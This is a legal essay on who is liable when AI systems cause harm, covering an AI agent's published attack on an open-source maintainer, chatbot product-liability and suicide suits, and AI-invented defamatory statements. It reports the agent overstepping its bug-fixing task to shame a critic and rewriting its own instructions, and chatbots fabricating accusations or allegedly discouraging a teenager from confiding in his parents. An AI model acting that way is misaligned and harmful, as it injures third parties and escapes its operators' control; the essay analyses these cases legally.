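In a harder case, in February 2026, an AI agent going by the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed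 an open-source developer*, the agent's user came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the episode a "social experiment".

The user had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own reminders, and blog frequently about its work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and the user switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A personality file called SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out", push back, and not stand down when it was right. The file also included instructions, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the user did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

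Most of the user's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". In a statement, the user denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but they come between two denials, so the user probably left out a "not". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the user told it to act more professionally. The user has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

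Outsiders cannot check this account because the user is anonymous and has not released activity logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted by itself, partly because it researched and wrote two posts of around a thousand words so quickly. He estimates a 20% chance that the user directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. If the user directed it, they are responsible for it as they would be for anything else they had someone write. The rest of this discussion assumes that they did not.

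The user can argue that nobody could fairly read "fix bugs" as authority to attack a critic, because the usual response to a rejected change is to improve it or argue for it in the same thread. That argument is decent, but the personality file supported the opposite reading, and "respond how you want" did not narrow what the file allowed. A human assistant with only these orders might honestly have thought that the boss wanted a sharp public reply, though probably not such a personal one.

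The instruction not to be an asshole fit so poorly with the other instructions that the agent Goff described would have asked what the user wanted, but this user had told the agent not to ask. A principal who forbids questions has weak grounds for complaining about a misunderstanding, and this is the strongest point against the user in the agency cases.

**Did the user adopt the post afterwards?** Principals can ratify an act that they never authorised. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, the court held that a principal had ratified a contract his agent made because, after repudiating it, he dealt with some of the goods and accounted for them at the contract price. The user's conduct over the six days is more naturally described as careless than as consent. Leaving the attack online while the agent kept working slightly resembles ratification, but the user gained nothing from the post, except perhaps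 the interest of seeing what happened next, and had at least told the agent to behave better.

If the agent had been an employee, the user would almost certainly have been liable, because blogging and answering comments were the assigned work and the post seems to have been an attempt to get the code accepted. The rule about not being an asshole would not have protected the user, just as the written orders did not protect the bus company. Since an AI system is not an employee, Shambaugh would have to prove that the user was personally careless. He could point to the personality file, the user's decision to let the agent publish unread posts under a standing order not to ask, and the user's failure to stop the agent after learning what it had done.

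Someone who hired a freelance programmer with equally little guidance would probably not be liable for the freelancer's rant, but Shambaugh could then have sued the freelancer. Here, only the companies behind the models could take the freelancer's place. The user arranged the job so that none of them could see all of it, and so cannot easily claim that one of them was in charge.

The developers might argue that they built to the user's specification, since their models only played the character in the file. That defence is weak because the file did not specify an attack on anyone, let alone with reasonable precision. "Find bugs and fix them" is a performance specification, and the method came from the system. The Shamblog stresses that the file was tame and used none of the tricks people normally use to get past a model's safeguards. If a model turns "have strong opinions" into a personal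 attack, its developer should have to explain why.

The developers can fairly reply that the user was a builder as well as a customer, because the user chose the software, set up the accounts and gave the agent permission to publish. Shambaugh's best guess is that the user wrote some of the lines in the file and the agent added or altered others. If so, the file was a little less the user's own specification. But the user ran an agent that could rewrite its own instructions, and apparently did not keep track of what it wrote.

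### "I could not have known it would do that"

Krook argues that users cannot predict what their agents will do, and cites the attack on Shambaugh as a real example. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent builds an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through freelance sites to set up the company and run the meetings. Neither the user, who is appalled, nor the developer foresaw a crime, and the people hired may not know what they are part of, so Krook sees a responsibility gap in criminal law.

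This is largely right about serious crimes, since most require intention, knowledge or at least recklessness. The gap may even be wider than Krook suggests. He thinks a user who asks for one crime will generally be liable for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. That was once the English rule, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention.

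The argument is much weaker when the question is compensation, because foreseeability in negligence concerns the general kind of harm, not the steps that lead to it. A parent who leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach can be negligent without predicting where the child will point it. Similarly, someone who tells an agent to push back against critics, lets it publish without review and orders it not to ask questions can foresee that it will sooner or later abuse someone, even if they cannot guess whom or why.

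Employers don't foresee each step their employees take either, but they are still liable for the harm that results. Employers can, however, interview, train and dismiss people, whereas users know almost nothing about how their model was trained. When someone asks an ordinary app to chase a refund, that difference is a fair reason to hold the company behind it responsible instead. The reason is much weaker when the user set up an agent with its own personality file and then ignored what it was doing.

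What people can foresee also changes. Shambaugh could call the attack on him the first of its kind, but the next person to run an agent this way will find it harder to claim that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. Krook's proposed reform builds on this by making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. It is hard to decide what counts as common knowledge, because most people who run OpenClaw have probably heard of MJ Rathbun, but most people who want a refund for a blender have not. Strict liability would also apply to users who knew of the risk and took every sensible precaution, even though ordinary negligence law would not hold them liable.

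## When is a harmful output a defect in the product?

People who use an AI app can't see how the developer trained the model or what the hidden prompt contains. Courts developed product liability for buyers who likewise had no way to check a car's brakes or the glass in a bottle. Because this liability is strict, the injured person only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

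These claims generally cover physical injury and damaged property, so the blender's maker, who lost only sales, would have to sue on some other ground. A burn is a better example. Suppose a user with a pan of boiling stock types "soup in blender" into a cooking app. The user doesn't specify whether the soup is hot or what kind of blender they have. The app tells the user to pour in the stock, seal the lid and blend on high. Steam builds up, the lid flies off, and the soup scalds the user's arm.

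### Three kinds of defect

According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), commercial sellers in the United States are strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product if its manufacture, design or accompanying information is defective.

A product has a **manufacturing defect** if it departs from its maker's own design, like a single bottle with a crack in the glass. The dangerous soup recipe doesn't fit this definition, even if most people who typed the same words got a safe one, because every user had the same model. The company designed the system to choose its words partly at random, so an occasional dangerous recipe is a result of the design. A botched update that deleted the safety instructions for some users would be closer to a manufacturing defect.

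**Design defects.** Many American courts apply a risk-utility test. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask the app about soup and blenders, and ten of them suffer burns that cost $20,000 each. Asking first whether the soup was hot would prevent eight burns and avoid $160,000 in harm. The engineering work and the annoyance to people making cold soup might cost $30,000, so the design without the question fails the test. It would pass if the question prevented only one burn every ten years, because the harm avoided would average just $2,000 a year.

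Latitude matters most here, because the company decided what to leave to the model. The alternative design could ask the user a question or use a safer default, such as telling everyone to let the stock cool. The injured user's expert could test either change by rerunning the prompt. The company's best reply is that asking about every gap makes a system tiresome to use, and that nobody can write a rule for every subject. This is a fair point for the developer of a general-purpose model, but a weak one for a company that sells a cooking app.

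Other courts use a consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Florida's Supreme Court chose this test in 2015 and does not require proof of an alternative design. California allows either test, but reserves this one for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Someone who types three words into a cooking app is relying on it to fill in the rest safely, even though most people know that chatbots make mistakes. Consumers' expectations probably rise as models improve, so an error that would have surprised nobody in 2023 could be a defect now.

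A product has a **warning defect** if its maker fails to warn about foreseeable dangers that are not obvious. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't warn a cook about the danger of steam. A useful warning would appear in the recipe, but the model would have to include it without being asked, and Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models were especially bad at meeting unstated requirements that apply only in certain circumstances. A warning also doesn't excuse a company that could easily have made the design safer.

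All these rules depend on foreseeable use, and short, unclear requests are among the most foreseeable uses of a chatbot. The company can see from its own logs how people type, so it would struggle to persuade a court that a request like "soup in blender" was misuse.

### Product, service or speech?

The defect tests apply only if the app is a product. Strict liability traditionally covers goods, not services, so a hairdresser who burns a client's scalp is liable only if careless. Courts have also been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A US appeals court rejected their product claim because the contents of a book are not a product. The court said aeronautical charts were different because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and it suggested that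 faulty software might also be a product. A recipe from an app resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts in some ways.

The best-known American ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she alleged the app's design manipulated users, partly by presenting the program as a real person and even a lover. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the defendants argued the output was protected speech or, if not, that the app was a service.

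In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and Futurism quotes her as saying the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But according to an account published by Middle Tennessee State University, she also found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that the company could assert that right for them.

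Critics thought the judge had dealt with free speech too quickly. FIRE, a free-speech group, said in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and pointed out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

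The line between the app and the ideas in it is also hard to draw. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But the design produces every sentence a chatbot writes, so this reasoning could make any harmful sentence a design defect. A more workable test would be whether the proposed fix would suppress an idea. A rule that a chatbot must never discuss death would do so, but having it ask whether the soup is hot or remind a teenager that he is talking to a machine would not.

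No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the parties settled in January 2026 on confidential terms. Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the app was defective. Other courts can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

### The suits against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, still under way in California in July 2026, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. They argue that OpenAI had a duty to build in protection for vulnerable users. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. The company has also blamed misuse, since its terms forbid users to bypass its safeguards.

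Other suits concern people who hurt others. A survivor of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss another woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the shooting has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

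On 7 December 2026 OpenAI made a similar request in the suits over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February. The victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and aiding and abetting the attacker. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

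The argument about psychotherapists is a serious answer to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. American law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers from a third person, and a rule that did would give AI companies a reason to monitor everyone's conversations. The argument is much weaker against a claim that ChatGPT itself gave dangerous help, because a maker has a duty to design its product with reasonable care whether or not it has a duty to report its customers.

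Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. A deliberate killing by someone else usually breaks the chain of causation unless the killing was foreseeable. If ChatGPT supplied only facts that the attacker could have found elsewhere in minutes, the attack would probably have happened anyway. Plaintiffs have a better case if they can show that the system suggested a target, improved the plan or discouraged someone from seeking help.

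The number of refusals doesn't settle this, because it shows that the safeguards often worked but not what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse. It may also undermine any argument that the danger was unforeseeable, since the system apparently detected something wrong 1,800 times. The conversations are much better evidence, and a federal judge has refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs entirely sealed.

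These users did more than give vague instructions. The attackers had violent aims of their own, and the system may only have helped with the means. But the allegation in *Raine* is that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his parents. If he never asked it to do that, this advice is the harmful feature hardest to attribute to him, whatever else he asked for.

### The new European rules

European legislators have settled one part of the American dispute by defining software as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) exempts only free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December), and older products stay under the 1985 rules. That cutoff will be hard to apply to apps that change every few weeks, though a new model launched in January 2027 will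 probably count as a new product.

It's less clear whether bad advice makes software defective. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court took the same view in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product. The newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The company behind the cooking app will rely on that case. The scalded user can reply that the company sold software for generating recipes, and that the software worked badly. The user has the better argument, because the preamble also makes manufacturers liable for harm from products they designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour.

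A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the company presents the product, and the instructions it gives
- reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release
- the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
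- the specific needs of the intended users.

The reference to learning partly answers Matthias's worry about machines like the learning lift. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after release, but not if it came from software or updates still under their control, or from a missing safety update. They also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence wouldn't help the maker of the cooking app, who could have found the dangerous recipe by running an ordinary prompt a few hundred times.

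The company holds the evidence of the AI's contribution, so the directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose it, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption, but it can't rely on its terms of service, because a contract cannot limit this liability towards the injured person.

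Claimants can recover only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who must bear the losses their AI agents cause. A business that sells an agent under its own brand would be strictly liable if the agent injured someone, but not if the agent only lost them money.

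Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but Austria was going to be late. Consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Private parties generally cannot sue each other under a directive that their country has not implemented, so an injured Austrian might have to rely on the old law or sue the state for the delay.

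The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but dropped it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some that product law doesn't cover. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

### Bad actors and autonomous systems

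The scalded user would have a weaker claim in England. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A smart blender that told its owner to add boiling stock would be covered, but an app that gave the same advice probably would not. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, but for now the user would have to prove negligence or rely on a contract.

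The taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), is mostly about such claims. It treats misuse by a bad actor differently from harm that an AI causes autonomously. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the treatment of misuse by comparing the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does. The criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation, and a bad actor's misuse of an AI usually does too. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances have to be before its developer is liable.

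A developer might argue that an AI's autonomous act breaks the chain of causation too, because it looks like an independent decision. But with no criminal to sue, the victim might then have nobody to sue at all. The taskforce compares the AI to a child, whose limited autonomy usually doesn't break the chain even when the child acts deliberately, as Mandagere explains. If an adult leaves a child alone with matches, the child's decision to light one doesn't excuse the adult. The taskforce therefore expects developers and deployers to answer for foreseeable kinds of autonomous act.

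When a user dictates a lie, the system executes the user's decision, as the knife does. When the user leaves a gap, the system has to interpret the instruction, and if it does so dangerously, no independent wrongdoer stands between the company and the harm. Most vague instructions fall somewhere between these cases. The user who told the agent MJ Rathbun to push back against critics wasn't clearly a bad actor, but the agent's attack on Shambaugh came partly from that instruction. The taskforce says much depends on what the AI could do, how autonomous it was, and how much supervision someone exercised or should have exercised. That is sensible, but it leaves most of the question for a court to decide.

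A model's breadth also affects its developer's liability. Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable in negligence, whereas the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build, usually isn't liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others didn't test enough. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure by selling a more general model, although letting that model act alone increases it. The lighter liability for foundation models makes sense if the business that adapts the model to one task also tests it for that task. But there may be no such business when a user connects a general-purpose model directly to their email and bank account.

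Few cases have tested the statement's reasoning, and a claim could fail because nobody can prove why an autonomous system did what it did. The statement acknowledged this problem when it warned of possible "liability gaps", according to the Law Gazette. Mandagere notes that the court may then take a generous view of the victim's evidence if the developer should have recorded the inputs and didn't.

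### Does product law ignore the user's part?

Product law can seem to leave no room for dividing responsibility between user and system, because the court is judging the product. Suppose the soup had scalded a guest instead of the user. Under the directive, the company could not reduce what it owes the guest by pointing out that the user's carelessness contributed, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the user.

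The user's conduct does matter, but mostly at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the product was defective. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the Commission's 2022 proposal would have required courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final text mentions only use, but under the preamble this still includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. Typing three words while the stock boils is well within that, but deliberately defeating the app's safeguards to learn how to make a blender explode is probably outside it, and a court could then find that the app was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect.

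Modification can shift liability from one company to another. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. The developer of a model used in someone else's app has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. If the owner of the cooking app wrote a hidden prompt asking for "bold recipes without fussy safety notes", the model's developer could use this defence, much as the workshop that built the ladder could rely on its customer's drawing. MJ Rathbun's user also changed how a model behaved, but someone who does this as a hobby, without supplying the result commercially, doesn't become a manufacturer.

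An injured user's own fault can reduce their compensation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A cook who knew about the steam and sealed the lid anyway would be in the same position.

So responsibility is still divided between user and system when the victim is an outsider, but crudely. If the user's instruction was foreseeable and the product handled it unsafely, the company owes the full loss. If the use was too far-fetched to make the product defective, the company owes nothing under these rules. This works for a three-word request, but less well for a conversation in which a user and a chatbot gradually make a plan more dangerous over several hundred messages, because no single message marks the point where foreseeable use ended.

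## Who is answerable for a false statement that the AI made up?

The blender's maker lost sales because of the false review, but nobody was injured, so the maker would have to rely on the law about false statements. The first question under that law is who made the statement, which is hard to settle when a user typed a product's name and the software supplied the rest.

### Reviews by customers who did not exist

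American regulators disagreed over this question in the case of Rytr, the service that turned "dog shampoo" into a happy dog owner's review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected in its *Complaint* that Rytr's reviews contained specific details with "no relation to the user's input". When one user typed "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", Rytr produced a review in which the supposed customer claimed to be a roofer and to have used the company for over two years.

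The FTC accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive shoppers. It also alleged that offering the review tool was an unfair practice because the tool had practically no legitimate use. The commission's main evidence was that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Rytr settled, and the order barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews, according to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

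Two of the five commissioners dissented. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, pointed out that Rytr wrote drafts, and that the FTC had not identified any that anyone had posted. She argued that even an inaccurate draft can help. For example, a dog owner who reads that a shampoo reduced shedding may remember that the shedding got worse, and write that instead. Users also chose the tone, whether the review was favourable and whether to post it.

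*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argued that the FTC's theory of Rytr's liability would apply equally to the makers of pencils, paper and printers. Ferguson accepted that a seller can be liable for a customer's deception if the product has no other use, or if the seller knows or has reason to know what the customer will do with it. But Rytr's tool could help people write honest reviews, and he saw no evidence that Rytr knew of dishonest ones.

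In December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* mostly follows the two dissents. It adds that the ban burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The lack of any published review was a real weakness in the case against Rytr. The comparison with pencils is much less convincing, because a pencil cannot invent details such as two years of dealings with a roofing company. Holyoak's list of what users chose does not include the facts that would have made the reviews false. It is also hard to see how an honest customer could have had 83,000 experiences with moving companies, so Rytr's own records arguably gave it reason to know.

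Still, the FTC's order against Rytr was too broad. It would have banned a tool that only turned a customer's own list of complaints into paragraphs, which is close to simply carrying out the customer's instructions. The FTC could instead have barred Rytr from adding facts about the customer's experience that the customer hadn't entered.

### Whose information is it?

The blender's maker usually cannot sue the shopping site where the review appeared. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, a court may not treat a website as the publisher of information that came from another "information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A site therefore has no protection for content it helped to develop.

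How much help is too much? The best-known answer comes from a 2008 federal appeals ruling about Roommates.com, a site for people looking for someone to live with. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, by choosing from set answers, and then matched people on that basis. It also gave them a blank box for comments, where some wrote discriminatory things. The court protected the site for the box but not for the compulsory questions. In its view, a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. (The same court decided in 2012 that the housing law did not cover choosing a roommate, so the site had done nothing illegal, but the test survived.)

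Under this test, the company behind an AI system may have protection for some answers but not others. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that the blender's maker is under investigation.

- **Quotation.** If an AI search tool quotes the sentence, the newspaper supplied the falsehood, and the company behind the tool probably has protection.
- **Summary.** A faithful paraphrase adds nothing to the falsehood, so the company has a reasonable argument for protection. It has a poor one if the newspaper wrote that the maker had been cleared and the summary left this out.
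- **Invention.** If no newspaper reported an investigation, there is no other information content provider to point to.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model predicts which words are likely to come next and generally doesn't copy a particular work. A company might reply that everything a model writes derives from other people's text, but that is misleading for this reason. When a name is rare in the model's training data, the result may be little better than a guess. An early version of ChatGPT wrote that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written academic articles about them. Such accusations read just like true ones and can include made-up quotations attributed to real newspapers.

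Henderson and his co-authors conclude that immunity depends on how a system works, and oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability. Design does matter, but a rule that protected only quotation would reward companies for building tools that repeat other people's lies word for word.

A citation doesn't prove that a claim came from the cited page. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that an Overview said he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that didn't say so. If he is right, the AI made up the claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026.

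Recent rulings on other technology also suggest that AI companies will struggle to use Section 230. In July 2025 a federal court in California denied protection to LiveRamp, a data company accused of compiling profiles of people, because the law does not cover a defendant who "contributes to or shapes the content at issue". Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, complains about the word "shapes", which could cover almost any website. But a company whose model writes every sentence could lose even under a narrower standard. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), in which the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses the issue, takes the position that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

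Section 230 also protects users of websites, so somebody who forwards another person's false email is often immune. The name-only reviewer probably could not successfully argue that the cut hand was the app's information, because they asked for a customer's review and presented the result as their own experience. That makes them responsible at least "in part". Someone who shares a screenshot of an AI Overview has a better argument, since they asked a question and added nothing to the answer. If a court accepted that argument, the victim could sue only the company.

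### What a defamed person has to prove

Defamation is the main legal claim for damage to a reputation. In the United States, the claimant must normally prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Courts presume harm for some accusations, such as that the claimant committed a serious crime. A private person or firm usually has to prove only negligence, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

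The blender's maker has a harder case, because the review criticizes the product more than the firm. The maker would probably have to sue for trade libel, a related claim that usually requires proof of lost sales and proof that the user knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A user who was merely careless might therefore not be liable.

These rules seem to require somebody with beliefs, so courts look for knowledge or carelessness among the people at the company. Actual malice is hard to prove this way because nobody at Google reads an AI Overview before the person searching does. It becomes easier once the victim has complained, because the company has then been told that a specific claim is false. Keene therefore stresses in his amended complaint, filed in October 2026, that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he says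 he told Google about them. Negligence doesn't require knowledge of the particular statement. It can lie in the design, for example if a system readily answers questions about an obscure person's crimes without any source.

In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first American defamation case over a chatbot to be decided on the evidence. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but when he tried again it described a suit accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit did not mention Walters. Riehl doubted the answer, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

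Walters lost on nearly every point. The judge held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings he had seen. She found neither negligence nor actual malice, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. Her reasoning on negligence matters most for later cases. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. In her view, releasing a system that sometimes makes things up was not negligent by itself. A claimant who could point to a simple check that would have caught the error would have a much stronger case.

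Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, may have a stronger claim than Walters. It sued Google in Minnesota in 2025 over an AI Overview claiming that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices, when he had sued other companies in the solar business. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after seeing such results. If it can prove that, it has the losses that Walters lacked, and as an ordinary private business it would probably need to show only negligence.

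Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, but he later dropped the case. He also sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Bard falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a prominent white supremacist. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss that case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which only allows him to try to prove his claims.

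Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck has an unusual theory of fault. He alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and that the chatbot told him so. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before any evidence, that an AI might be able to review its own programming. That was reasonable so early in the case, but the chatbot's answer should count for little at trial. If Bard invented crimes when someone asked about Starbuck, it could just as easily have invented a plot when he asked why. Google's training records and internal messages would be far better evidence.

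### "Users can check"

AI companies often respond that people know not to trust an AI's answers. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of their disclaimers.

A few months later, on 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected a similar defence and granted an interim injunction to two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Someone had searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The Overview answered "Yes" and described how the supposed scam worked, including hidden subscriptions and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publishers to unrelated firms. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that concerned another company and did not mention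 the publishers.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, and so was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. German courts do treat ordinary search results that way, because a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists. But the Munich court held that the statements in an Overview were Google's own, because Google's AI had weighed and combined the pages, arranged the answer under its own headings, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could also have checked those statements by comparing the Overview with its sources.

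The court accepted that users could open the links and might know that they should, but readers' ability to check a false statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. German law already applies this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. An Overview likewise makes sense by itself, and it would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources anyway. The court also worried that limiting Google's liability would leave victims without adequate protection, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages for a claim those pages never made.

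This ruling covers more than made-up claims. Google was also responsible for some that resembled complaints on review sites, because the Overview had reworded them without any apparent check. An American court might have given Google more protection for the same statements.

The judgment is modest in other respects. An injunction in Germany doesn't require fault, so the court did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew or should have known, and it awarded no damages. It left open whether Google must check an Overview before anybody complains, because the publishers had already complained in February and got a request for more information three weeks later. The publishers also lost on two of the statements they wanted banned. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

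Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, compares Google's defence to that of a friend who confidently gives you directions to a restaurant and adds that he is only human. When you get lost, he says you should have double-checked, but he still owes you an apology.

The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than they appear to. In the Georgia case, Riehl, a journalist, had a specific reason to doubt the summary because he had already seen ChatGPT respond that it could not open the link. In the Munich case, someone searching for a publisher had only a general notice. The publishers also could not make readers open the links, whatever those readers were supposed to know.

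### What each of them could have checked

A person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally treated as publishing it again, so attributing the statement to an AI is no better a defence than attributing it to another person. For both the user and the company, each party's liability still depends on its own fault. Each should answer for failing to make checks it could reasonably have made.

With the blender review, the user knew whether the lid had cut their hand and could have caught the false statement by reading one paragraph. The company could not know what had happened in the user's kitchen, but it could have built the app to compare each draft with the request and flag any experience the user had not mentioned. Only the company could have discovered how often the app made up injuries.

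The checks are different when the statement is about somebody else's life. If an AI tells a user that a local builder has a conviction for fraud, the user has no personal knowledge to compare it with. The user can still open the source or search for a news report, and anyone who publishes such a serious accusation without doing either is careless. It would be harsh to call someone careless for repeating a wrong opening date for the builder's firm.

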